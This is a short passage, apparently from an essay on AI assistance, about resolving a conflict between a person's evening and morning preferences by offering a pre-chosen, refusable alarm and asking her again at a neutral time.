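An assistant can often reduce this conflict by offering help that the person chooses in advance and can still refuse. The woman with the alarm could ask for one that she has to walk to the kitchen to switch off. This would support what she wants in the evening but still leave her a choice in the morning, and a mistake would mean only a short walk. It would still favor her evening preference, since she sets the alarm then, so the assistant could ask her again when she is neither setting the alarm nor being woken by it, such as on a Sunday afternoon.
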